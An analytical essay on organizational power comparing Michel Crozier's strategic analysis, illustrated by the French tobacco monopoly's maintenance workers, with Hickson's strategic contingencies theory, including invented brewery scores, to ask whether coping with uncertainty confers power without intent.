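# Whether coping with uncertainty gives power in an organization without strategic intent

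## How two theories came to tie power to uncertainty

In an organization, a clerk or a repair crew sometimes gets its way more often than a manager does. One standard explanation is that people gain power when others rely on them to deal with uncertainty. Two theories develop this explanation, one by the French sociologist Michel Crozier and the other by a team around the British organization researcher David Hickson. They are usually said to disagree about whether people must deliberately use that reliance to gain any power from it.

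Suppose a company exports industrial chemicals, and three people in its customs office work out how to declare each shipment. The border rules change every few weeks, and nobody else at the company keeps track of them. Salespeople check with the office before they promise a delivery date, and production planners schedule their runs around its answers. When one of the three is ill, much of the company has to reschedule its work. None of them has ever thought of using this to their advantage. They handle files in the order they arrive, and would be surprised to learn how many people are waiting. Does the customs office have power?

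It is easy to say that the office has power, because so many other people's plans depend on what it does, and about as easy to say that it doesn't, because nobody in the office wants anything from the salespeople or has ever tried to get anything from them.

### Uncertainty and the division of labour

In an organization, uncertainty is a lack of information about future events that makes the outcomes of the organization's choices hard to predict. A machine may break down tomorrow or run for another year, demand may drop, or a ministry may change a rule. This causes trouble because people have to act before they have the information. A planner, for example, has to book a production run before anybody knows whether the product will get across the border.

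A craftsman who works alone faces all of this uncertainty himself. An organization divides the uncertainty along with the work. It would be wasteful for every salesperson to study customs law, so the company leaves it to three people, and after a few years the salespeople could not manage without them. These specialists cope with the uncertainty, meaning they deal with it so that other units can work as if it were smaller or absent. They can do this without removing the uncertainty. The customs office cannot stop a government from changing a rule, but it can learn of the change early and tell the planners which shipments to move forward. The planners can then continue their work, but they now need the customs office, which may need them much less.

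In *Actors and Systems* (1980), Crozier and Erhard Friedberg, his former student and later colleague, base their account of power on people's unequal ability to cope with an organization's uncertainties. They argue that those who can cope because of their situation, resources or competence have an advantage. They see uncertainty as the basic resource in any bargaining. Without it, nobody has any choice about how to solve the problem, and an automatic device could handle it.

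More rules do not necessarily make an organization less dependent on particular people. Crozier had already remarked, in the introduction to his 1964 book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, that standardization and predictability seemed to bring a growing dependence on the people an organization cannot do without. In a later chapter, *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, he argues that no set of rules covers everything, and that whoever controls one of the few remaining sources of uncertainty has considerable power over the people it affects. The fewer such sources there are, the stronger the position of those who control them. If the rules fix everyone's pay, duties and promotion, people can bargain only over what the rules leave open. Crozier calls such a matter a zone of uncertainty. Rules do not settle it and others depend on it, so whoever controls it can bargain.

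Crozier and Friedberg separate "objective" uncertainties, such as those of techniques and markets, from artificial ones that people create through the distribution of authority or the channels of information. Both can exist in the customs office. Everyone is uncertain about what the border authorities will do next month, but only people outside the office are uncertain about when it will handle a particular file, and the office could increase or reduce that uncertainty as it liked. The distinction matters for the question of intent because someone who wanted to exploit the office's position would probably start with the uncertainty it controls.

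### From a footnote to a theory

The idea is older than either theory. Crozier and Friedberg credit the Americans James March and Herbert Simon with first reasoning this way, though in what they call a logical and nonsociological form. Crozier turned the idea into a claim about bargaining between groups and supported it with case studies of French public administration, including the state tobacco factories.

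*Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, a short recollection Hickson published in 1989, describes how he took up the idea. The University of Alberta, which was expanding on the province's oil wealth, invited him over from England for two years from 1968 to set up a research team. He had come across a footnote on page 175 of *Formal Organizations*, an early textbook by Peter Blau and Richard Scott, which said that Michel Crozier in France was about to publish a book suggesting that power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty. Hickson proposed that the Alberta team develop and test this idea.

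Five people developed the theory, adding ideas from David Mechanic and Joan Woodward, and then chose organizations to test it on. They started with small breweries and moved on to packaging factories, because each had the same easily understood set of departments. Hickson approvingly calls the result a textbook example of positivist research design. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) published the theory in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*. They trace the distribution of power in an organization to its division of labour, and a department's power to how well it copes with uncertainty, how hard it is to replace and how central its work is.

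Crozier writes in a footnote that he could read the same textbook, by Blau and Scott, only after his own book had gone to the printer, and that he found they converged with him on many points. It is less clear how Blau and Scott knew of his book before it came out. According to the publisher's text in the Brazilian edition, *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, Crozier wrote the book during a stay at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, an American research institute, and debated its thesis with specialists there. Blau and Scott may have heard of it that way.

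A recollection written two decades after the event deserves some caution. But Crozier and Friedberg give the same account from the French side, tracing the idea from March and Simon to Crozier and then to a number of English-speaking sociologists, with Hickson among the earliest. They had an interest in claiming priority, but Hickson credited Crozier even though he had nothing to gain by it. It is fair to conclude that the Alberta theory began as an attempt to develop and test Crozier's idea, not as a rival to it.

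The footnote, however, contained a rather thin version of Crozier. As Hickson remembers it, the idea was that power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty, with nothing about strategy, bargaining, or what anyone wants. The Alberta team must have known the rest, since the book had been out for several years when they began. Still, a claim about who controls what is much easier to test across a sample of breweries than a claim about how people act strategically.

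Crozier and Friedberg disliked that kind of testing. They complain that researchers in the English-speaking world compare samples of organizations using very fuzzy indicators, and that structural-contingency theories, which explain an organization's form by its circumstances, are "unduly deterministic". They instead interview people at length and reconstruct what each group is trying to do. Part of the apparent disagreement about intent may therefore come from method, since asking people about their situation and prospects will reveal strategies, whereas comparing departments will mostly reveal positions. But Crozier and Friedberg do not name Hickson's theory as a target, and elsewhere in the same introduction they cite him as one of the Europeans who had been more open than the Americans to their view of power.

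### Power and dependence

"Power" covers several things, and the customs office looks different under each of them.

"Power to" is the ability to bring something about, and "power over" is the ability to affect what other people do, including against their wishes. One can increase without the other. The customs office has plenty of power to, since it gets chemicals across borders. Kuty (1997), in *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts*, stresses that Crozier and Friedberg see power not only as something one person takes from another but also as what allows people with different aims to cooperate at all. On that view, having a customs office gives the whole company power to export, and everyone in it benefits. The argument about intent concerns the open question of whether the office also has power over the salespeople, since nobody doubts that a department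 can be useful without meaning to be powerful.

Having power also differs from exercising it. If the three clerks could get a larger budget by letting files pile up, they arguably have power over the company even if they never do. They would exercise it by letting the files pile up, or by hinting that they might. The distinction is harder to apply if the salespeople start bringing the clerks coffee and filling in the forms with unusual care, to avoid being at the bottom of the pile. The clerks have done nothing, but their position has changed how the salespeople behave. One can call this an exercise of power, an effect of merely having it, or neither.

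Dependence is easier to define. A depends on B to the extent that A needs what B provides and cannot get it elsewhere. This definition follows the American sociologist Richard Emerson, who then equated B's power over A with A's dependence on B. The salespeople depend on the customs office in this sense, whatever anyone in the office thinks or wants.

### Three grades of strategy

"Strategy" also needs clarifying, because it can mean a plan in somebody's head or a pattern that only an outsider sees. For example, the customs office might turn down an offer to train a fourth clerk.

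The three may refuse because a fourth clerk, once trained, could do the work without them. Refusing for that reason is a deliberate strategy, which means knowingly using or preserving an uncertainty to gain advantage over others. Crozier and Friedberg report a real case from the tobacco factories, where the maintenance workers hid the machines' plans, probably deliberately, and so defended their position as experts.

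Or the three may refuse because, as they say and believe, they are busy and training is a nuisance. An observer still notices that the refusal keeps the office indispensable, as every earlier refusal did. This is an inferred strategy, meaning behaviour that an observer can explain as serving the actor's advantage, whether or not the actor is aware of it. Much of what Crozier and Friedberg call strategy may be of this sort. In a study of six Parisian insurance companies between 1956 and 1958, researchers found that the policy writers, at the top of the office hierarchy, were the most likely to find their work interesting and also the most likely to be dissatisfied with their situation. Employees at the bottom tended to say that their work was dull but their situation was satisfactory, although their pay was very low. Crozier and Friedberg explain this by treating the answers as moves in an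 unspoken negotiation. Policy writers could safely use the importance of their job to press for better conditions. Employees at the bottom felt too exposed to complain about their situation, so they complained that the work was dull and offered their loyalty as a reason to give them something better.

That ingenious reading may well be right, but it does not show that any secretary had such a plan. Crozier and Friedberg assume that conduct always makes sense from within the actor's situation, however senseless it looks, and they defend this assumption on the grounds that it is useful in research. An investigator who assumes this will nearly always find a strategy, so an inferred strategy is weak evidence of what anybody intended.

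Finally, suppose that the office accepted the offer and trained the fourth clerk as soon as somebody asked, and that it still takes files in order of arrival. Nothing the clerks do protects their position, so an observer has no strategy to infer. Their work still affects everyone else, but that does not seem to be enough for power. A storm in the North Sea can hold up the same shipments for a week, and nobody would say that the storm has power over the sales department.

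Does power need intention? If it does not, how does it differ from dependence? One answer to the second question, the reduction objection, is that "power" without intention is only another word for dependence, so calling the customs office powerful adds nothing to the observation that people need it.

The two theories are usually read as giving opposite answers to whether power requires intention. On the strategic reading, drawn from Crozier, uncertainty gives power only to an actor who uses it strategically. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Crozier on actors and organizations* (2013), reads Crozier and Friedberg this way, as theorists of strategic action by people who deliberate. A portrait of Crozier in La Vie des idées likewise presents him as describing people who play with the structures around them and try to turn them to their advantage. On the structural reading, drawn from Hickson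 and colleagues, a unit gains power by coping with uncertainty, being hard to replace and being central, whatever it intends. In the title of their theory, "strategic" means important to other units' work and does not imply a plan.

The texts may not fully support this contrast, though it is a reasonable place to start. Crozier and Friedberg use the words "more or less conscious" when they describe what their analysis brings to light, which is far from requiring a plan. Crozier also writes of low-ranking employees in French public agencies whose opinions could decide important affairs "simply because of their fortuitous occupation of a strategic position". Hickson's side does not fit the contrast perfectly either. In the 1971 theory, a department gets its power through *control* of what other departments need, and it is not obvious that three clerks control anything if they have never noticed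 the queue outside their door.

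## Crozier's account and how deliberate a strategy has to be

In each of the French state's tobacco factories, about fifty maintenance workers dominated a shop floor where they had no formal authority. Their power came partly from their position in the factory and partly from what they did to protect it. Crozier drew much of his theory of power from their case. It is also good for testing whether power needs intent, because the research covered both what the workers could do and what they did.

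### A factory with little left to decide

Crozier called the organization the Industrial Monopoly because he could not name it in print. It had about 10,000 workers and more than 2,000 office staff and managers, spread over thirty very similar factories. A factory had employed a thousand people or more when production was done by hand, but needed only 350 to 400 after machines were introduced. There were good technical and economic reasons to merge the plants, but management never tried because it feared the staff and the local politicians who wanted to keep the jobs.

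These factories faced little outside pressure. Another branch of the administration handled most of the selling, so hardly anyone in a factory could gain much from knowing what customers would want next year. Crozier regarded the Monopoly as a natural experiment in which he could watch staff relations develop without much disturbance from markets.

His team studied three factories in and around Paris closely, and about two-thirds of the thirty more briefly. In those three, they interviewed a sample of production workers, half of the maintenance workers, all the shop supervisors and members of the management, then discussed the results with representatives of each group. Because the Paris factories were close to head office, they applied the rules more strictly than provincial factories did and had fewer quiet local arrangements, more tension and less cooperation. Crozier thought they showed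 the system in its purest form, which is a fair reason to study them, but the hostility he found was probably milder elsewhere.

Rules determined who worked at the Monopoly, where they worked and what they earned. The factories had to fill four out of five production jobs from lists of people with a legal claim to state employment, such as war widows, war orphans and disabled veterans. For the remaining jobs, the staff had won priority for applicants with a relative already working there. Production workers, two-thirds of them women, had complete job security and earned the same wages in Paris as in a small provincial town. Seniority determined which machine they worked at. When a post fell vacant, even temporarily, it went to the most senior volunteer in the same grade. If nobody volunteered, the newest person in the shop had to move.

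The shop supervisors were left with little to do except keep records. Every morning they called the roll and worked out who had to go where, but the deputy director had to approve their decisions, and union delegates objected whenever a rule left room for doubt. The supervisors could hardly punish anyone and had no say in how the work was organized. A supervisor who cannot treat one worker better than another has no power over them, and the workers have none over the supervisor, since their duties are fixed and they have nothing to offer or withhold. Crozier compares the independence of people in such a system with that of someone who does not work for wages.

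Even the directors had surprisingly little to do. One liked to joke that he was there to write reports and process papers, and that serving the public was a by-product.

### When a machine stopped

No rule could predict when a machine would break down or how long it would take to repair. The raw material was uneven, which made the machines harder to set and maintain.

When a serious breakdown caused a long stoppage, production workers could be transferred. The seniority rules also governed these transfers, so a worker with few years of service might lose her place because somebody else's machine had failed. She could not repair the machine herself, and her supervisor could do little for her because repairs came under the technical engineer. A factory usually had only one technical engineer, so everybody had to wait for the maintenance workers to make the repair.

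Crozier and Friedberg, who return to the case in the appendix to *Actors and Systems*, report from the interviews that the maintenance workers asserted their superiority over the production workers, sometimes aggressively. The production workers officially submitted but resisted indirectly, and each group made caustic remarks about the other. There was almost no such feeling between the production workers and the supervisors, even though the supervisors were formally in charge of them. Crozier and Friedberg considered the maintenance workers the real bosses of the shop.

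Many supervisors seem to have reached a similar conclusion. According to Crozier, they took no pride in any part of their work, rarely held strong opinions and often gave inconsistent answers. The few who fought back were much more dissatisfied than their colleagues, but were also the only supervisors who still cared about the Monopoly's affairs.

### What came with the job and what the workers added

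Much of the maintenance workers' advantage came with the job. Only they could repair the machines, and the Monopoly's arrangements helped keep it that way. It recruited them separately from everybody else, through difficult tests, and very few people moved between staff categories. Most were toolmakers who set and repaired the production machines, while others were boilermakers, electricians or joiners. They made up about an eighth of the people in a factory.

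The maintenance workers' power did not make them all well off. The older ones earned excellent wages for their trade, but pay depended so heavily on seniority that the younger ones earned much less than they could have elsewhere, especially in regions with high wages. The rules fixed the pay scale, and even they could not avoid it. Their power brought them other benefits, such as deference from the production workers, considerable freedom in their work, and the upper hand in the union.

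They also took steps to keep their advantage. They hid the maintenance bulletins as well as the machine plans, as Crozier and Friedberg report. Without these papers, a newcomer would have had to learn the machines from the people who already knew them. A supervisor or engineer who doubted that a repair needed two days would have had little to check that estimate against.

The maintenance workers also kept the conflict out of view, as the researchers discovered when they presented the raw results at the factories without comment. The researchers had worked out beforehand how each group would probably react. Most of the maintenance workers rejected every finding that did not fit their stance of aggressive domination, but the union officials among them chose their words to make the earlier attacks sound less sharp. Crozier and Friedberg explain that publicity would have threatened an arrangement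 that suited the maintenance workers very well, so the officials "tried to confuse the issue".

Both kinds of conduct protected the maintenance workers' position, but neither created it, since the machines would have broken down anyway. Hiding the plans made it harder for anybody else to learn the repairs, and playing down the conflict gave management less reason to look for a remedy. If somebody had posted the plans in every shop, the production workers would still have depended on the maintenance workers for repairs at first, and probably for months. The maintenance workers' advantage would have begun to shrink only once other people had learned to read the plans and were allowed to act on them.

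The maintenance workers' conduct therefore seems to be a better explanation of why their power lasted than of why they had it. One could object that their position was the result of earlier conduct. They were strong in the union, whose delegates policed the seniority rules that left the supervisors with so little authority, and an earlier generation may have fought for those rules partly because they weakened everyone else. But that would show only that somebody had once acted strategically. A young toolmaker who arrived in 1955 and had never thought about any of this would still have had people depending on him from his first day.

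### Power as a bargaining relation

Crozier thinks power exists in the relations that everyone in an organization has with everyone else, rather than at the top, where someone could seize it. In these relations, people find out who wins, who loses, who leads and who depends on whom. Even people at the bottom have some power. How much they have depends on how unpredictable their behaviour is and on their control over some source of uncertainty that matters to the common goals.

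In the tobacco factory, a maintenance worker knew almost exactly what a production worker would do, because the rules prescribed her tasks, her machine and even her next transfer. She did not know when he would come to repair her machine or how long he would take. She therefore had good reason to please him, whereas he had no such reason to please her. He would have lost this advantage if somebody could have written a rule for repairs as detailed as the rules for everything else.

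This is why people fight to bind others by rules and to keep their own work free of them. Crozier observes that the maintenance workers owed their privileges to the fact that no rule could be introduced for what they did, and that they firmly opposed changing the system as a whole. Weaker groups can also use rules to their advantage. French civil servants had a way of striking by following every instruction to the letter, which brought their offices to a standstill. Management then discovered how much it had depended on people's willingness to do more than the rules required.

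Unpredictability cannot be enough for power, though. The machines in the tobacco factory were as unpredictable as the maintenance workers, but nobody would say the machines had power. Unlike the machines, the workers could make their behaviour depend on how others treated them, and power requires at least that ability. A maintenance worker could come sooner for someone who had been polite. He did not have to plan this for it to matter, and perhaps he did not even have to notice he was doing it.

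Crozier then writes that people with such an advantage have an "irresistible" tendency to make themselves indispensable, to keep their private arrangements secret, and to keep whatever their power rests on uncertain and inaccessible to others. In this passage, secrecy protects a basis of power that people already have, and Crozier presents it as a result of the way power works. This is close to the structural reading, although people usually cite Crozier against that reading.

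### How a researcher finds a strategy

Judging how deliberate a strategy has to be requires knowing how the researchers decided that there was a strategy at all. Crozier began by listening to people, and the portrait of him in La Vie des idées (2024) places him near "grounded theory", a method in which researchers build a theory from what they find in the field instead of testing one they already have.

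Crozier and Friedberg illustrate the method with a deliberately crude example. An investigator visits an office where junior employees do extremely monotonous work, yet almost all of them say that it is interesting, that they can take a fair amount of initiative and that they are quite satisfied. Crozier and Friedberg want the investigator to assume that the employees have a reason for their answer and to look for it, rather than conclude that the work has dulled them too much to see it for what it is. He compares their answers with those of other groups and asks what sort of situation would make such answers sensible. Crozier and Friedberg call this the method of anomalies because it starts from behavior the investigator did not expect.

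He then tries to work out the "game" that these people are playing. Crozier and Friedberg use this word for a structure that leaves everyone several strategies but makes some of them much worse for the player than others. In the Monopoly, the researchers began with the maintenance workers' aggressive tone and the production workers' grudging submission. They supposed that the two groups were struggling, with very unequal resources, over how much arbitrary power the maintenance workers could get from breakdowns. If so, the struggle should also affect relations between production workers and supervisors, and the lack of feeling between them fitted this explanation.

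The interviews could have shown something else, so this was a real check, but only on who depended on whom. Even if the maintenance workers had been as innocent as the three clerks in the customs office, and had repaired machines in the order they stopped with no thought for their own advantage, the supervisors would still have had nothing to decide. The production workers would still have had no reason to feel strongly about the supervisors. The finding supports the claim that maintenance workers held a powerful position, but it does not show what they intended.

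The reactions to the survey results are better evidence of intentions, since people who take care to play something down usually know it is there. But the researchers still had to infer those intentions. A union official who softened his colleagues' remarks might have been protecting their hold over the shop, or he might have been embarrassed by their manners and worried about unity in a union that also represented production workers.

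### The case for deliberate strategy

The strategic reading has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, uncertainty gives power only to people who follow a deliberate strategy. In the weak version, an inferred strategy is enough, even if the people who follow it are unaware of it.

Much in Crozier's texts supports the strong version. In his 1964 book, he rejects the idea that the members of a bureaucracy merely react to what it does to them. He bases his explanation on people's active tendency to use whatever means they have to increase their privileges. In his 1971 article *Sentimientos, organizaciones y sistemas*, he contrasts his approach with the study of relationships in small groups and says that his own favours the conscious, the rational and the organized.

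The later book also often makes strategy sound deliberate. Crozier and Friedberg describe players who accept losses early in a game in the hope of turning it round later, which is hard to do without some foresight. They explain people's attitudes as "a sort of anticipatory computation of wins and losses". They also think that people in earlier times played games in organizations but would not admit it, because religion, morality and patriotism made the subject taboo. Saying that people would not admit to the games suggests that they knew about them.

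Crozier and Friedberg's disagreement with social psychology is perhaps the best evidence for this version. Psychologists had tended to explain people's attitudes at work by their upbringing and past experience, whereas Crozier and Friedberg explain them by the opportunities people see ahead of them. In their phrase, opportunity makes the thief, and his history matters mainly because it affects which opportunities he has and whether he can take them. On this account, people do not need a worked-out plan, but they do need to see their opportunities. The three customs clerks would have no strategy, because they do not know how many people are waiting for them.

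### The case for inferred strategy

However, Crozier and Friedberg require much less deliberateness when they explain their assumption of strategy. In a note to the appendix, they call it a heuristic, or aid to research, meant to help in understanding every part of a social field, including the irrational, unconscious and involuntary parts. Since the assumption covers involuntary parts too, the strategy it refers to can hardly have to be deliberate.

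Readers sometimes rely instead on the words "more or less conscious", which are weaker evidence than they look. In the English translation, the phrase describes the system of relations to which the actor adjusts, not the actor's strategy. A person can be unaware of that system as a whole and still know very well why they hid a maintenance bulletin. The remark in the book's introduction that people build organizations "half consciously, half unconsciously" has the same limitation, because it is about organizations, not anyone's strategy within them.

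They treat what people say in interviews as signs from which an investigator can infer a strategy, without those people having to confirm it. If an interviewee fails to mention a conflict that everyone else talks about at length, his silence may reveal his position as clearly as a long speech would. An attitude that simply reflects someone's circumstances may be a sign of resignation. Crozier had already argued in 1964 that withdrawing from an organization and doing the minimum can be a rational response to poor rewards. People can behave in these ways without having thought them through.

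It is also not clear whose strategy the researchers found. In the Monopoly, members of the same group gave remarkably similar answers about anything open to negotiation, and what a person said in private could differ from what he said in public. The group harshly punished members who broke its norms. A maintenance worker may have put away the plans because his colleagues would have made his life miserable if he had left them out. To an outsider, the group was preserving an uncertainty to its own advantage, but perhaps only a few union officials thought of it that way, and the rest were keeping their colleagues happy.

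The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu similarly argues that people's acquired dispositions can produce moves that look organized like a strategy even though nobody had a strategic intention. In *Crozier on actors and organizations*, Little suggests that Crozier and Friedberg's emphasis on action within constraints has something in common with Bourdieu's theory of practice. But Bourdieu can do without intention because he explains conduct largely by the dispositions people bring with them, and Crozier and Friedberg have replaced most of that explanation with the opportunities people see. They therefore need to explain how an unconscious strategist sees an opportunity, and the appendix does not do so.

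The weak version still seems the fairer reading, because the note on the heuristic is where they say most directly what they mean by assuming strategy, and the language of calculation may only be a vivid way of describing the heuristic's results. The maintenance workers probably did hide the plans deliberately, but a theory can include such cases without requiring every case to be deliberate.

The weak version makes it very hard to find anyone without a strategy. One could say that even the customs clerks follow a defensive strategy, because taking files in order of arrival protects them from accusations of favouritism. If that counts, then everyone who does anything sensible has a strategy, and it means little to say that power requires one. The claim stays meaningful only if the behaviour has to use or preserve the uncertainty itself, which would include refusing to train a fourth clerk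 but not working through files in order of arrival.

Even with this restriction, the tobacco factories cannot show that power *requires* a strategy. Showing that would take a group that was in the same position as the maintenance workers, did nothing to use or protect that position, and had no power. The Monopoly had no such group, and researchers who assumed from the start that people act strategically could not easily have recognized one. The case does show that a strategy is not enough. According to Crozier and Friedberg, the production workers also had a strategy, but they still had to wait for the maintenance workers.

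### What an automatic device could handle

Crozier and Friedberg's remark that an automatic device could handle a problem that involved no uncertainty also supports tying uncertainty to people who choose. In a note to the remark, they call the comparison between human systems and self-regulating ones the basic fallacy of the cybernetic analogies then gaining ground in social science. They complain that nobody who proposes cybernetic models of society thinks about power.

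This makes sense in the tobacco factory. If a device had corrected every machine fault before anybody noticed it, nobody would have waited for the maintenance workers, and there would have been nothing to bargain over. Crozier makes the same point more generally when he says experts have power only as long as nobody can reduce their task to a routine.

Devices can handle problems that involve no uncertainty, but it does not follow that coping with uncertainty takes a person. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees although nobody knows what tomorrow's weather will be. That is a lack of information about a future event, and the thermostat copes with it well enough that the people in the room can forget about the weather.

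Crozier and Friedberg would presumably answer that the thermostat faces no uncertainty in their sense, because somebody has already decided what it should do at every temperature. They do write that uncertainty leaves people a substantial margin of freedom in choosing a solution. But if only someone with a choice can face uncertainty, then only someone with a choice can gain power from it, and the strategic reading is true by definition, whatever the evidence about organizations. If uncertainty just means a lack of information about what will happen, it remains an open question whether something that copes without choosing could have power. The remark also gives little guidance about a device that does choose between several workable solutions, as AI agents that pursue goals can do.

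### The charge of determinism

According to La Vie des idées, probably the most central premise of Crozier's work is that people always find some margin of freedom within the constraints on them. He and Friedberg therefore objected to rival theories mainly for leaving people no room to choose, and they found structural-contingency theories too deterministic.

Crozier and Friedberg accept that an investigator should learn about the technology, the formal rules and the economic limits. From these he can learn which actions are impossible and which have become easier, but not which of the remaining options people will take. Crozier and Friedberg consider that the only interesting question, and he can answer it only by going to the organization and studying the relations that people have formed there.

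Some evidence for this comes from a very different kind of maintenance work. Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, used strategic analysis to compare how operations and maintenance staff worked at each plant. Bourrier found that the plants pursued reliability and effectiveness with quite different strategies, even though the dangers of nuclear power might be expected to dictate a single way of working. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a technology determines what the people who work with it will do, although two plants are a small sample and may have differed in other ways that mattered.

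The charge of determinism is thus a good one against anyone who claims to predict conduct from circumstances. It less obviously applies to a theory like Hickson's, which uses a department's place in the organization to predict only who will have power. Such a theory can leave people entirely free to use their power well, badly or not at all.

Crozier and Friedberg also rely on circumstances more than their objection would suggest. They name a person's situation as one source of his advantage in coping with uncertainty, and they explain his attitudes by his situation within the game rather than by his character. They concede that researchers could do without the notion of attitudes if they could observe the games directly and measure people's capacities. Researchers use interviews to learn about the structure of the games because nobody can see it directly.

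They do not accept that the structure determines what people choose. In the tobacco factory, an outsider who knew only the rules, the machines and who was able to repair them could have predicted that production workers would have to wait for maintenance workers, but not that the maintenance workers would hide the plans or that their union officials would be so careful about what they said in front of the researchers.

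## Hickson's account and what it means by position

Hickson's team wanted to predict who would have power in organizations in general, not only in a closely studied factory. Earlier writers had mostly treated power as something a person has over subordinates. Hickson's team instead compared departments and wanted to know, as Hickson later put it, why some have more say than others.

In this theory, a department's position is its place in the division of labour, meaning what it does, who else could do it and whose work it feeds into. Position is separate from rank, although the 1971 paper uses "positional power" for the authority that goes with rank. Clark (1978), in *Theorising organisational power and politics*, quotes the paper as calling authority legitimate because it is "normatively expected by some selection of role definers", which means roughly that the people who decide what a job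 involves expect its holder to have that authority. The heads of engineering and accounting in a brewery may have the same authority, and Hickson's team wanted to explain why one of them might still win more arguments.

### A definition without a will

The team define power as the determination of one social unit's behaviour by another. Nakano's (中野, 1980) detailed Japanese review of the theory, *組織内権力とコンティンジェンシー*, traces this definition to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The sociologist Max Weber had earlier defined power as the chance of carrying out one's will even against resistance, which means nobody can have power without wanting something. The team's definition mentions neither will nor resistance.

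Nakano points out that definitions of this kind leave open whether they cover only relations that people intend and are aware of, or also relations that nobody has noticed. Dahl's "get B to" may suggest that somebody is trying, while "determination" neither suggests intention nor excludes it. Maintenance workers who keep a shop waiting on purpose determine its behaviour just as much as workers who have never thought about it. The definition therefore allows for power without intention but does not establish that there is any, so the structural reading goes a little beyond it.

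Because Hickson's team studied departments, it could also easily leave out intention. People have intentions, but it is much less clear whether an accounting department does, and the team could compare departments without settling this.

### Coping with uncertainty

In the theory, each department handles its own share of the organization's uncertainty. Marketing deals with customers, for example, and engineering with machines that may fail. Nakano explains that the team understood coping as the gap between how uncertain a department's inputs are and how reliably it works despite this. They called this gap the degree of shock absorption. Coping gives the other departments a "pseudo certainty".

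A department can cope with uncertainty by prevention, as when marketing advertises to keep sales from falling. It can also supply information, as when engineers work out how often a pump fails and warn the brewers before the next failure. If a problem has already occurred, the department can absorb its effects, for instance by reprocessing poor raw material until the brewers can use it.

The first hypothesis is that the more a department copes with uncertainty, the greater its power. Facing uncertainty does not give it power by itself. A marketing department that cannot foresee what customers will order and passes every surprise on to production faces plenty of uncertainty but gives nobody a reason to listen to it. Other things being equal, the most powerful department is the one that copes most effectively with the most uncertainty.

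Nakano regards this emphasis on coping as an advance on Crozier. That seems slightly unfair, because Crozier's maintenance workers would have had no power if they couldn't repair the machines. Unlike Hickson, though, Crozier made people's power depend partly on how unpredictable they are to others. A repair crew that always fixes breakdowns within an hour would have little power by that criterion, because others know what it will do. In Hickson's account it would have a great deal, because everyone else can forget about breakdowns.

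Crozier's maintenance worker gains power by leaving other people uncertain about him, which a person might well do on purpose. Hickson's department may gain power without intending to, because making other people more certain is simply its job.

### Being hard to replace and being central

A department gains little power from coping with uncertainty if someone else could do it equally well. In the 1971 theory, substitutability is the organization's ability to get the same results without the department. The second hypothesis is that a department has more power when its substitutability is lower. Economists say much the same about monopoly, and Emerson had already identified the availability of alternatives as one of the two things that determine dependence.

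Emerson's other factor was how much A wants the goals that B can help it reach. Nakano remarks that this is hard to measure because it depends on what people feel, and credits Hickson's team with replacing it with centrality, which an outsider can observe. Centrality has two parts, each with its own hypothesis. Workflow pervasiveness is the extent to which a department's work connects with the work of other departments. Workflow immediacy is how quickly and severely the organization's final output would suffer if the department stopped. A finance department usually connects with nearly every other department, but the factory can run for some time without it, whereas stopping production also stops the output.

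Emerson's account required the dependent side to want something, even if only unconsciously. The 1971 theory replaced wants with workflows. This removed a measurement problem, but it also meant that a researcher could work out the scores even if neither side wanted anything.

### How the conditions combine

The fourth hypothesis is that the more contingencies a department controls, the greater its power. A contingency is a requirement of one department's work that is affected by what another department does, such as the bottlers' need for a working machine. Coping, low substitutability and centrality together are supposed to give a department control of contingencies that matter to the others.

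Hickson's paper gives no formula for how the conditions combine to produce power. Clark quotes it as explaining power by dependence on contingencies that arise from "various combinations" of the conditions, and objects that it doesn't specify how central a department must be or how hard to replace. According to Nakano, each condition is necessary but none is sufficient, so a department that scores high on one may still have little power if it scores zero on another. If so, the scores can't simply be added, because a high score on one condition would make up for a zero on another. Multiplying them would meet the requirement, and so would taking a department's lowest score as its power.

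Hickson's team did not measure control directly when they tested the theory in 1974. Nakano compares control to a tank in which the other variables mix, and doubts that anyone could measure it. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) later recast control as a moderating variable, one that changes how strongly the other conditions affect power.

### Four departments in a brewery

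Each brewery in the team's sample had engineering, marketing, production and accounting departments. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10. Centrality is the average of pervasiveness and immediacy. The last column multiplies coping, difficulty of replacement and centrality, which is one way to meet the requirement that all three be present.

| Department | Coping | Hard to replace | Pervasiveness | Immediacy | Centrality | Product |
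|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 8 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 448 |
| Engineering | 7 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 336 |
| Marketing | 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 225 |
| Accounting | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 40 |

Only the ranking is meaningful, because coping has no natural unit. Production ranks first, although it is neither the best at coping nor the hardest to replace. Accounting has the most connections but ranks last, because it handles little uncertainty and beer production would continue for weeks without it.

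Each row of the next table changes one score and leaves the others as they were.

| What happens | Score that changes | New product | Predicted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside firm offers to repair the machines | Engineering, hard to replace: 8 to 4 | 168 | Production, marketing, engineering, accounting |
| Malt quality becomes erratic and production cannot correct for it | Production, coping: 8 to 3 | 168 | Engineering, marketing, production, accounting |
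| Engineering takes over the vehicles, the laboratory and the office equipment | Engineering, pervasiveness: 4 to 10 | 504 | Engineering, production, marketing, accounting |
| The owners switch to fresh beer, brewed only to order | Marketing, immediacy: 4 to 10 | 360 | Production, marketing, engineering, accounting |
| New machines never break down, but only the engineers can set them each morning | Engineering, coping: 7 to 0 | 0 | Production, marketing, accounting, engineering |

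When the malt becomes erratic, production faces more uncertainty and loses power, because it can no longer protect other departments from that uncertainty. When the owners switch to fresh beer, marketing overtakes engineering without doing anything differently. But this second result depends on the rule for combining a department's scores. If a department's power is its lowest score, marketing stays behind engineering, because marketing is still fairly easy to replace. The published theory does not determine which prediction is right.

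In the case of the new machines, production still needs the engineers every morning and cannot get their work elsewhere, so it depends on them in Emerson's sense. Under the product rule, however, they have no power, whereas simple addition would rank them third. In a real brewery they would probably rank above last, which is a reason to doubt that coping with uncertainty is strictly necessary for power.

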